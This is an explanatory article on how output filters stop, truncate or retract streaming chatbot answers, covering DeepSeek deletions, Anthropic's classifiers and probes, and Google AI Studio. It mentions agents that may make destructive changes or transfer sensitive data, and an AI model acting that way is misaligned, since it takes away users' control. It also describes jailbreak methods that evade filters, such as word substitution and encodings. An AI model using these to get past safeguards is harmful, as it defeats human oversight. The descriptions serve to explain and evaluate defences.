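# What Users Experience When Output Filters Cut AI Responses Off Midstream

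## What stands between the model's words and the screen?

An output filter is an automated check, separate from the AI model, on the text the model writes. In many chat products, it runs while the answer is still appearing, so it can stop, erase or replace an answer the user has already begun to read.

In 2025, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders published *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an investigation of Chinese chatbots. Its testers asked DeepSeek, one of the most popular, to list China's Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the entire text vanished after the letters "Liu…" began to appear, the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, a human rights defender who received the Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017.

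A language model can't delete an answer from a user's screen by itself. It only adds words to the end of a text, so some other software must have removed the answer. DeepSeek has not explained which software did this or what rule it followed, and the company did not answer the group's questions about its moderation policies. DeepSeek also deleted an answer when the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan, replacing it after a few seconds with "Let's talk about something else."

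### From token to screen

Language models write in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The model computes the next token from the text so far, adds it to that text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. At fifty tokens a second, for example, a 600-word answer takes sixteen seconds.

A product can make the user wait those sixteen seconds and then show everything at once. This is the default for software that uses OpenAI's models through its API, the company's programming interface for outside developers. The alternative is streaming, where the product shows the answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's example is a ten-word joke about atoms that arrives in twelve pieces, the first of which is just "Why". Streaming lets the user start reading almost at once, but before anyone can check the end of the answer. OpenAI also warns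 developers that unfinished text is harder to judge. A paragraph that opens with a list of household chemicals may turn into a safety warning or into instructions for making something dangerous.

The earliest place for a check is in front of the model. An input filter reads what goes in before the model answers, and that can be a good deal more than the user's message. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, runs such checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. They cover files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services, so, as the company tells its users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, text that the user never typed can cause a block. (A block here means any intervention by a filter that keeps the user from getting the answer the model was giving or would have given.)

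An output filter can check a model's text before the user sees it or while the text is already streaming to the screen. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for companies that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, describes checking first as the default. The system holds back a chunk of the answer, checks it, releases it, and goes on to the next, so the user sees vetted text arrive in chunks. Amazon's cloud service also works this way by default, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. An answer can still be cut off midway, since the first four chunks may pass and the fifth may fail.

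Microsoft's customers can also choose to display text immediately while the filter checks it in parallel. In that case, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 170 English words. *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page about OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit, describes the same approach. The input checks finish first, the output checks run during streaming, and prohibited text "may briefly appear". Developers can also wait to check the text until the answer is complete. OpenAI can supply moderation scores with an answer, but only at that point, when the user of a streaming product may already have read all of it.

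Microsoft gives an example of a filter that runs while the text is streaming. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The request passes the checks for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the model starts sending the lyrics one word at a time. The stream then ends with a signal that the filter has detected protected text in a passage just under a thousand characters long.

### Four ways an answer can stop

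A filter is one of four events that can leave a user with part of an answer or none, and all four are disappointing in much the same way.

| Event | What happens | What the user tends to see |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model itself declines, in its own words | A complete, ordinary-looking message |
| Input filter's block | A filter flags the request, or something else the model would read | A notice or an error, and no answer |
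| Output filter's block | A filter flags the answer as the model writes it | Part of an answer that stops or disappears, often with a notice |
| Technical stop | The answer hits a length limit, or the connection or server fails | Part of an answer, sometimes with an error |

Software can distinguish these cutoffs more easily than people can. Anthropic's API attaches a reason to every answer it returns. According to the company's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the program receiving the answer can see whether the model finished naturally, reached the developer's length limit, or filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. A stop by a safety classifier has its own label, while a server failure is returned as an error instead of a stop reason.

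Users have to infer from what they see why a response stopped. A refusal written by the model usually appears at the same pace as any other answer and addresses the specific request, while a stock notice may appear faster. When the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked Baidu's chatbot Ernie about police beating people in the city of Jiangyou, the reply appeared suddenly instead of word by word, and the testers took it to be prewritten. Retrying can also help identify the cause. After a length limit, the user can often type "continue" and get the rest, and a dropped connection may well work the second time. Anthropic advises developers in *Handle streaming refusals* that a blocked request usually fails again if it is sent unchanged to the same model.

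These clues are often unreliable, partly because of how companies word their messages and labels. ChatGPT at one time broke off whenever it reached the name "David Mayer". Users saw the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and had to open a new chat to continue, as The Independent reported under a headline that began *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*. The "I" suggests that the model refused, but the timing points to a filter, because the response stopped just as it reached the name. Anthropic's API similarly labels a stop by a classifier as a "refusal", while a response in which the model declines in its own words looks to the software like a normal answer. A developer who copies the label into a notice will tell users that the model refused when a filter stopped the response.

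A filter block can also look like a technical fault. In a February 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a user called JDA described an assistant that searches a forensic engineering firm's case files. When staff searched for forklift accidents, the factual descriptions of injuries triggered a violence filter, and the search failed with an error about a "BodyStreamBuffer". Few people would guess from that error that a filter had blocked the content.

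When nothing appears on the screen, users can't tell whether an input filter caught the request or an output filter caught the first chunk of the answer while the system was holding it back. Asking the chatbot is little help, because the filter is a separate program. Unless the developer passes the filter's decision to the model, the model's explanation will be a guess.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

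A filter uses a classifier, a smaller automated system that scores text for signs of prohibited content. OpenAI's moderation model returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, with higher numbers meaning more confidence that the text belongs in that category. For example, it gives a frame from a war film a violence score above 0.8. A score does not block anything by itself, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the filter acts. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Microsoft's filters grade text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and by default they block medium and high in both prompts and answers.

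Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the company's system of input and output filters, gives the example of a chemical weapons filter that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. These invented scores show how such a filter might rate four answers. A recipe for mustard gets 0.03, and plain instructions for making mustard gas get 0.97. A schoolbook account of the 1917 gas attacks at Ypres gets 0.62 because it shares much of the instructions' vocabulary. A second set of instructions, which replaces the chemical names with kitchen words, gets 0.48.

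At a threshold of 0.5, the filter handles the first two correctly but blocks the history lesson (a false positive) and lets the disguised instructions through (a false negative). Raising the threshold to 0.7 lets both through, while lowering it to 0.4 blocks both. The harmless history lesson scores higher than the harmful instructions, so no threshold gets all four right, and only a better classifier could fix that.

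Refusals can also be false positives. OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the model is refusing to help with, so a filter with a crude rule may cut off the refusal.

### What filters look for, and why a trained model gets one

What counts as prohibited varies from company to company. OpenAI's thirteen categories cover harassment, hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and advice on illicit acts, with separate categories for graver forms of several of these. Microsoft adds optional checks for existing text, such as song lyrics, and for code from public repositories. The list in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers cyberattacks, biological harm and other breaches of its usage policy. It also covers work that could help to build competing AI models and attempts to make a model write out its internal reasoning, two entries that protect Anthropic's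 business at least as much as the public. Anthropic says that harmless work can set off the cyber, biology and AI-development checks. In China, the state sets part of the list. According to Reporters Without Borders, a 2023 interim regulation bans AI-generated content liable to incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image.

Filters that act on a stream have a short history. The sample streams in Microsoft's guide are time-stamped 2023. Anthropic published its classifier system in February 2025, and starting with the Claude 4 models, released that May, its API has reported when a classifier stops a streamed answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (June 2025) contrasted detectors that judge a finished answer with a monitor that reads each token as it arrives and can stop the answer midway. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic still aimed its filters only at chemical,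 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By autumn 2026 it had the longer list above, and a user whose request was blocked on one model could often get an answer from another.

All of these companies could leave the job to the model, since developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and a second system costs money to run. The main argument for adding filters is that they make jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's training, much harder to find, though not impossible. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. 86% succeeded without filters and 4.4% with filters on input and output, which required 23.7% more computing. In a public trial in February 2025, the filters held for five days against people trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, but four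 participants got through all eight on the sixth and seventh days.

Companies have other reasons to use filters that have less to do with attackers. A company can adjust a filter to a new kind of attack without retraining the model behind it, and Microsoft lets each customer set its own filter thresholds on the same model. Whether a company releases a product to the public can also depend on its filters. Anthropic had previously released models as capable as Fable 5 only to a small number of vetted partners, and it presents its filters as the safeguard that made general access possible.

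Companies check answers, even though this can interrupt the user, because the question often doesn't reveal what the answer will contain. A request for a list of Nobel laureates is harmless, but the reply may include a forbidden name. Similarly, the protected text of "Hey Jude" appears only in the answer. Jailbreakers exploit this gap on purpose. One of the successful methods in Anthropic's trial was to replace a dangerous word with a harmless one, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman. An output filter provides a second chance to catch such an exchange by checking the answer itself. Attackers also used ciphers and other encodings to prevent the output classifier from recognising the content, which was also among the most successful methods in the trial.

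## How does a filter decide to stop an answer that has already begun?

An output filter on a stream rescores the answer so far each time the model adds a token or a short batch of tokens, and it stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. The filter has to judge unfinished text, and it may do so hundreds of times in one answer, with a chance of making a mistake each time.

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two versions of its filters, the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers and a January 2026 successor that does the same job with a small fraction of the computing power.

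### From written rules to a trained classifier

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what the filter should block and what it should allow. Anthropic's list for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with getting around export controls and supplier checks. The list of permitted topics is much longer. It includes the chemistry of baking, the colours of fireworks, school laboratory procedures and "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", which should cover a schoolbook account of the gas attacks at Ypres. It also includes fake IDs and phishing scams, because this filter is meant to catch only chemical weapons.

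A classifier learns from labelled examples, most of which Anthropic generates with a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes questions that cover the rules, then a harmful and a harmless answer to each question. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also adds harmless text from contractors so that the training data includes plenty of ordinary material. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate a new set of examples.

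### Scoring an answer that isn't finished

The 2025 output classifier is a small language model with an added component that uses the model's internal state after each token to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Because this estimate includes text that hasn't been written yet, the filter can stop an answer before anything prohibited has appeared in it. The classifier stores its intermediate results from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the answer at every check.

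During training, each example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer. At first, Anthropic compares that label with the filter's score at every token. Over the first three-quarters of training, it gradually switches to comparing the label with the highest score so far. In use, the highest score determines whether the filter stops the answer, because a stop is final. If the score crosses the threshold at token 50, the answer ends there, even if the score would have fallen again by token 80.

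Anthropic first limited how many harmless requests the filters could block. On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the filters could add at most half a percentage point of false positives in longer conversations and could block at most 5% of single questions. The company then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting these two limits and a similar third one.

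This version needed 23.7% more computing, almost all of it to read inputs. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude's own traffic, the average input, which can include files and earlier messages, was 19,323 tokens long, while the average answer was 607. The input and output classifiers were the same size, and answers made up only about 3% of the text they read.

### Reading the question and the answer together

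An output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question, such as when "water" stands for a nerve agent. In the 2026 version, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the question first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens, taking the question into account each time.

This classifier worked better but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers. Anthropic reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm from the first classifier leads to a second check rather than a block, but a miss is more serious because the second classifier never checks that exchange. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its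 internal tests.

The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that. Newer models and more efficient software saved more compute than the cascade did. Together, these changes reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

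OpenAI also uses two tiers, but according to Anthropic, the fast classifier for GPT-5 only determines whether the content relates to biology. *PGuard* (2026), a filter for models that handle both images and text, can also use two tiers, with a fast model that scores every token and a slower one that reasons about whatever the fast one flags.

### Probes on the model's own activations

Running the lighter classifier on every exchange accounted for most of the remaining computation, so Anthropic looked for a method that needed even less. While a language model writes, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the model uses them to choose the next word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a raw score. A score of zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful, and a higher score means harm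 is more likely. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations to write the answer. In Anthropic's example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe on a large model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that judges each token separately produces erratic scores, so Anthropic averages them over 16 tokens in training. Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 (a 2% chance of harm) and one scores +8 (99.97%). Without averaging, that one token would stop the answer. The average of all sixteen is −3.25 (a 4% chance), so the answer continues. The drawback is a short delay when an answer does turn harmful. If every new token scores +8, the average doesn't rise above zero until the sixth. In Anthropic's tests, both longer and shorter windows made the probe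 worse. In live use, the company replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this means storing only one number.

Anthropic also changed the probe's training to give more weight to tokens that already have high scores. Within one answer, a token at +2 counts about 400 times as much as a token at −4. If every token counted equally, a list of household chemicals that can open either a safety warning or dangerous instructions would be labeled "harmless" in one answer and "harmful" in the other. The probe would learn to give the list a 50% score, although nothing in it is harmful. With the new weighting, the probe can score the list as harmless and raise the score only when the instructions begin. Training also heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer, which suits a live filter because a single alarm ends the answer.

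In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the filters, the probe did almost as well as the classifier, which takes more compute. The probe would be a poor filter by itself because it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. But the two tend to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic chose the best weights for the average on the same data it used to measure the improvement, which overstates the improvement a little, although equal weights did nearly as well.

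The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it on to the classifier. For that share, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, for example, the total is −0.25, slightly on the harmless side.

| Design | What runs | Filtering cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
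| 2025 design | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade | Cheap classifier on everything, expensive one on about 10% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | Probe on everything, classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds about 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. Testing turned up two weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old design's rate, and that difference could be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is more convincing, though Anthropic changed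 some of the test questions and rewards during the testing.

### Why the stop can come late

The harm in an answer is usually spread over many tokens. "Heat", "the" and "mixture" are harmless words, and a filter needs much of the surrounding text to tell a dangerous procedure from a jam recipe. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable decision, while a check on the finished answer comes too late, so their filter checks after each sentence. *FreoStream* (2026), which describes another streaming filter, notes that such filters lack the tokens the model has not yet written.

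Training data makes the problem worse because most datasets label whole answers. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a label doesn't show where the harm begins. To find that point, Alibaba's Qwen team cut each harmful answer off after each token and had several language models continue it (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). If at least 85% of the continuations were harmful or borderline, the token became a candidate for the starting point. Another model then read only the text up to the cut and judged whether it was already unsafe. This second check was necessary because some models will continue almost any opening in a harmful direction.

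Training a filter with labels inside each answer, not just on the whole answer, can greatly improve its ability to catch harmful answers before they are finished. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, trained one filter with labels on whole answers only and another with 128 additional labels inside each answer. The two were about equally accurate on finished answers. On unfinished answers, with thresholds that wrongly stopped 5% of harmless answers, the first filter caught 19.9% of harmful answers and the second caught 83.5%. A filter's accuracy on complete texts is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on a stream.

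The Qwen team measured how promptly its streaming filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reacts. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and in about 86% of cases the filter's first flag fell in that sentence. Answers that included the model's written reasoning were harder, since reasoning is long and informal. There the filter flagged 66.8% of cases within 128 tokens, or nearly a hundred words. Checking unfinished text also cost some accuracy. On average, the streaming version scored about two points lower than a sister model that reads whole answers. (The scale is F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one number, with 100 as a perfect score.)

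Zibakhsh and colleagues tested the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a probe called SingProbe, and their own filter, ToRA, on the same 813 answers. ToRA shares most of its computation with the model it guards. They compared all three with false positives limited to 5% of harmless answers, and then to 1%.

| Filter | Harmful answers caught (5% / 1% allowance) | Median delay in tokens (5% / 1%) | Extra time per token |
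|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model | 84.7% / 61.0% | 7 / 17 | 86% |
| SingProbe, a probe | 71.8% / 48.5% | 7 / 12 | 1.6% |
| ToRA, a shared model | 83.6% / 59.5% | 5 / 8 | 3.5% |

All three filters missed more harmful answers and reacted later when they were set to stop fewer harmless ones. The measured delays are only a few words long, but they exclude harmful answers that the filter missed. The extra time for a separate filter looks worse here than it would in a large commercial product, because the model being filtered was tiny and no bigger than the filter.

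*From Judgment to Interference* measured how much of a harmful answer its monitor had to read before stopping it. On average, the monitor needed the first 18%, and its F1 score, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, was above 95. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within their first 10% and over 80% within their first 30%. Harmful answers in the dataset average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, which a user watching a live stream could already have read.

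These results probably make early detection look easier than it is, because the monitor also reads the user's question. Nearly all the harmful answers in the dataset (12,677 of 12,837) followed a harmful question. About 68% of the answers to harmful questions were harmful, compared with under 2% of the answers to harmless ones, so the question was already strong evidence of whether the answer would be harmful. A filter has less evidence when a harmless question leads to a prohibited answer, as with the Nobel laureates.

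A late stop matters most if the user has already received the dangerous part. Anthropic tested how often this would happen with its 2025 system, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. It cut each answer at the token where the output classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model then judged the text before the cut to be already harmful in 117 cases (1.17%). The test assumed that the stream stops the moment the score crosses the threshold, but in an earlier trial, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

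### Hundreds of checks on one answer

Suppose a filter checks a harmless 500-token answer after every token, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.9999^500, or about 95.1%, so the chance of a wrongful stop is about 4.9%. In general, with n checks and a false-alarm chance of p per check, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

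The risk of wrongly stopping an answer grows with its length, reaching 18% at 2,000 tokens. To wrongly stop only one in 2,000 answers of average length (607 tokens), a filter would have to raise no more than one false alarm in about 1.2 million checks.

In practice, each check reads almost the same text as the one before, so the results are far from independent. The check at token 301 covers the same 300 tokens as the previous check, plus one more. If a passage about gas masks triggers a false alarm at token 300, it will probably trigger another at token 301 and may keep doing so for the rest of the paragraph.

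A filter stops fewer harmless answers when its false alarms come in runs than when they are independent. At one check per token, a thousand harmless answers of 500 tokens each need 500,000 checks, which produce about 50 false alarms at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the alarms are independent, they fall in about 49 different answers, so the filter wrongly stops 4.9% of the answers. If they come in runs of 20, there are only two or three runs, and the filter stops two or three answers, or about 0.25%, because the first alarm in a run ends the answer. Each check is equally error-prone in both cases. In the extreme case, where all 500 checks on an answer are right or wrong together, the wrongful-stop rate is the same as for a single check, 0.01%.

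*From Judgment to Interference* reports figures for a real filter, which falls between these extremes. A classifier trained on complete answers correctly passed 93% of harmless ones, but only 63% when it checked every unfinished version of each answer. Independent checks with a 7% error rate would have stopped half of the harmless answers after ten tokens and practically all of them by the end. The actual losses correspond to about seven independent checks per answer, even though the average harmless answer was over 200 words long. The comparison is rough because unfinished text is harder to judge and the researchers allowed the classifier several flagged tokens before it stopped an answer.

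Checking less often doesn't solve the problem if the classifier was trained only on complete texts. Yu and colleagues ran several such classifiers after every sentence of long answers that included the model's reasoning. The Qwen team's whole-answer model had an F1 score of 95.3 on the finished answers, but it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. SentGuard, which was trained on unfinished answers, wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers on average across five datasets and caught 90.5% of harmful ones within their first two sentences.

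Another remedy is to require more than one flagged token before stopping an answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream acts only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe. If flags were independent, this would almost eliminate wrongful stops, cutting the 4.9% in the example to about 0.0005%. In practice, flags come in runs, so the rule mostly removes isolated spikes and does little about a harmless passage that looks suspicious throughout. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* waits for a set number of flagged tokens anywhere in the answer. Raising that number from one to ten increased the share of justified stops from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. The paper suggests a low number for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

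A company can also measure wrongful stops per answer directly, by running the filter over complete harmless answers and adjusting the threshold until it stops few enough of them. Zibakhsh and colleagues did this for their comparison, but the result depended on which harmless answers they used. When they tried the 5% threshold for Qwen3Guard-Stream on a different set of safe answers, the filter stopped 8.6% of them.

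## What happens to the text already on the screen?

When a filter stops an answer midway, the user can already see part of it, and the developer has to decide what happens to that part. Truncation ends the answer and leaves the visible text on the screen. Retraction removes the text and usually puts a notice in its place. A developer can also delay the text, either by holding back each chunk until a filter has checked it or by pausing a suspicious answer for an additional check.

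| Display choice | What the reader loses | What harmful text can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back until checked | A short wait, smooth streaming, and everything from the failed chunk on | Only what the filter misses |
| Pause for an extra check | A longer wait, and possibly the whole answer | Only what the check misses, if nothing appears before it ends |
| Truncate | The rest of the answer | Whatever appeared before the filter reacted, and it stays |
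| Retract | The whole answer, including the harmless part | The same text, until it disappears, or for good if someone copies it |

A product can combine these methods. Microsoft's default filter, for example, holds text back but can also truncate a response, because chunks that have passed can stay on the screen when a later one fails.

### Text appears faster than people read

A model generating fifty tokens a second writes about 2,250 words a minute. Adults typically read around 250 words a minute, so the text appears about nine times as fast as they read.

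Suppose a filter holds back 100 tokens, or about 75 words, at a time. The model takes two seconds to write the first chunk, so the user waits two seconds longer than with ordinary streaming, plus however long the check takes. After that, someone reading from the top will hardly notice the buffer, because 75 words take 18 seconds to read and the next chunk is ready in two. The delay is more annoying when the user wants to skip to the last line or the model is slow. At ten tokens a second, the same buffer takes ten seconds to fill.

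Suppose the product shows text immediately, and the filter erases a 600-word answer just as the last word appears, after sixteen seconds. A reader who started at the top has read about 67 words, and the other 533 disappear unread.

The same lag can protect the reader. Suppose the answer turns harmful at word 300 and the filter reacts 170 words later, roughly the longest delay Microsoft allows for the filter that runs in parallel with the stream. By then the reader has reached about word 52. If the product retracts the answer, the reader never reaches the harmful passage, but if the product truncates it, all 470 words stay on the screen and the reader reaches the harmful ones about a minute later.

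These figures don't apply to someone trying to obtain harmful text, who can copy or record it without reading it. Retraction may keep a reader from coming across something disturbing by accident. It does much less to stop a person who has asked for dangerous instructions and expects them to vanish. That person also loses less than the ordinary user, who had no reason to save anything.

### Holding text back until it passes

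Holding text back is the only one of the four methods that checks every answer before the user sees it. AWS describes this as the more accurate but slower mode of its filter.

Developers do notice the delay. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit used to build AI products, covers complaints that OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud stream slowly and in big chunks. It lists a fix reported by some users, which is to switch the output filter from its default setting to "Asynchronous Filter", the mode that displays text immediately and checks it in parallel. A developer who does this gets faster text, but people may read words before the filter has checked them. The toolkit also offers a function called smoothStream, which releases the chunks as a steadier flow of words but doesn't change when the filter checks them.

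Microsoft's faster mode also carries a legal risk. The company promises to defend customers who are sued for copyright infringement over a model's output, as long as they keep certain filters on. A condition dated May 2024 in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* removes this protection from text that the asynchronous filter flags as protected after it has been sent. Computer code stays covered if the customer complies with the licence that the filter cites. In the "Hey Jude" example, a customer who displays the first verses before the warning arrives would therefore bear the copyright risk for them. By then the lyrics have left Microsoft's system, so removing them from the screen is up to the customer's own software.

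### Pausing a suspicious answer

Holding back every answer slows down every user, so OpenAI delays only some answers. It tells developers that it may delay an answer when someone using their product appears to be violating OpenAI's policies. It currently applies such restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. An additional check runs before the user sees any of the answer, which starts to stream only if it passes. OpenAI presents this as a mild first measure, since it can also cut the person off from its models completely. It suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait.

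OpenAI's guidance doesn't specify how much of the answer the model has written when the check runs. If the check needs the complete text, a 600-word answer will start at least sixteen seconds late, compared with two seconds for the 100-token buffer. However, checking the whole answer avoids many of the mistakes that filters make on unfinished text.

In June 2026, OpenAI described a similar check for GPT-5.6 in its programming interface and in Codex, its coding tool. Codex users saw a notice that their request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". Then either the answer continued or users saw a second notice, "This content can't be shown". Some users could also retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI told users that a notice did not by itself mean they had broken any rules.

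The content of a request or an answer could trigger this check. If an account had recently sent many requests about cybersecurity or biology that OpenAI's systems rated as potentially risky, the check could also apply for a while to every request the account sent to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. Further requests of this kind could extend the period. OpenAI also planned to apply these account-level checks across Codex and ChatGPT. A security researcher who had spent the week testing software in Codex might then have to wait for a dinner recipe in ChatGPT because of that earlier work.

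OpenAI's later, shorter version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, also covers ChatGPT but no longer mentions account-level checks. It is unclear whether OpenAI ended those checks or only stopped describing them.

Some of OpenAI's checks can also interrupt an answer that has already begun. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain can receive an error mid-stream if a classifier flags a request as suspicious. As with other interrupted answers, the developer must then choose whether to leave the partial text on the screen or retract it.

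OpenAI uses another kind of pause for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that a monitor can stop one of the company's Astra models if the agent may have misunderstood its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. This monitor checks for mistakes by the agent, not for prohibited text. Sometimes the user can compare the findings with what the agent was supposed to do and allow it to continue. On mobile devices, however, the chat may end without a detailed explanation or any way to resume it.

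### Names that stop an answer, and answers that vanish

In late 2024, ChatGPT truncated its responses at the name "David Mayer". Other names had the same effect, including Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Users lost few words, but they had to abandon the conversation and start a new chat.

Chatbots were already retracting answers in February 2023. That month, Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts for Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, including hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. An apology for not knowing how to discuss the topic then replaced the list. Roose had already seen enough to describe the list in the transcript he published, so the deletion drew attention to the text it removed.

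DeepSeek's disappearing answers, such as the list of Nobel laureates and the reply about Taiwan, are the best-known examples of retraction. The list vanished partway through, but in other cases DeepSeek has deleted an answer only after finishing it. The blog post *Trying to understand the stupid Chinese AI censorship* describes a conversation about APT31, a hacking group that the American and British governments link to the Chinese state. DeepSeek's first answer, which set out the accusations and China's denials, stayed on the screen. The blogger then asked about the Czech government's claim that the group had attacked its foreign ministry. DeepSeek wrote a long answer and deleted it once it was complete. The blogger regenerated the answer several times, and each version was different, but every one disappeared at the end.

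DeepSeek mentioned human rights in Xinjiang and Hong Kong near the beginning of the deleted answer, yet continued to the last line. A filter that looks only for forbidden names would probably have stopped it sooner. The blogger suspected that the system adds up a score for the whole answer, but a single check of the finished text or a slow filter running in parallel would produce the same result.

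The blogger's results with Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, look more like the Nobel case. An answer about Winnie-the-Pooh, a character Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping, disappeared after it mentioned Xi by name, while a version that didn't name him stayed on the screen. These were one person's informal tests, but Reporters Without Borders and DW independently saw DeepSeek remove answers in the same way.

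These deletions take a good deal of harmless information away from ordinary readers. The Nobel list contained several scientists, and much of the Czech answer was about European foreign policy. The deletions also don't keep the text secret from anyone prepared to save it. The blogger saved the deleted Czech answer and published it in full, and would have preferred an outright refusal to an answer that appears and then vanishes.

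Systems sometimes retract answers for reasons other than dangerous or politically sensitive content. According to the same post, Meta's Llama 4 model in WhatsApp deleted finished answers in languages that Meta did not yet consider properly supported.

### The change in Google AI Studio

Google AI Studio is a website where people can try out Google's Gemini models. Around 10 or 11 March 2026, users began to report that the site had started erasing blocked answers instead of cutting them short. The longest record of their complaints is a thread on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*. The person who started it had used the site for fiction and role-play for more than a year. Previously, when the filter acted, the answer stopped but the text already written stayed, so the writer could change the wording or continue the story from there. After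 the change, the model would write for a while, and then a "Content blocked" notice would replace the entire answer.

Users posted examples from before and after the change. Before the change, one user's long fantasy scene broke off in the middle of a battle, at the words "fire spe…", and the user told the model to continue from there. After it, another user lost a scene in which a superhero frees a young man from an electronic collar. A screen recording preserved the last visible lines, in which the young man touches his neck and realises that he is free, but the user could still only guess what had set off the filter.

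Users lost non-fiction answers too. Someone who used AI Studio to analyse articles and subtitles wrote in the thread that long answers were disappearing midway, leaving them with nothing after the wait. In a separate post, *Strongly recommend optimizing 'Content blocked'!*, a user described being in the middle of a well-written paragraph when the whole answer vanished. Another user, in *Feedback regarding strict Safety Filters in Google AI Studio*, pointed out that people couldn't edit a flagged answer once it was gone. Several complained that erased answers still counted towards their daily quota.

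Many users also believed that the filter had become stricter. They reported blocks on a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother and on a waiter recommending wine. AI Studio has settings for harassment, hate, sexual content and dangerous content, but a user complained in *Why expose safety controls in AI Studio if they don't actually work?* that answers were still blocked when these were off. A user in the main thread quoted Logan Kilpatrick, who leads AI Studio at Google, as saying that the visible settings were a very old set of filters, kept as a fallback for early Gemini models, and no longer applied in most cases.

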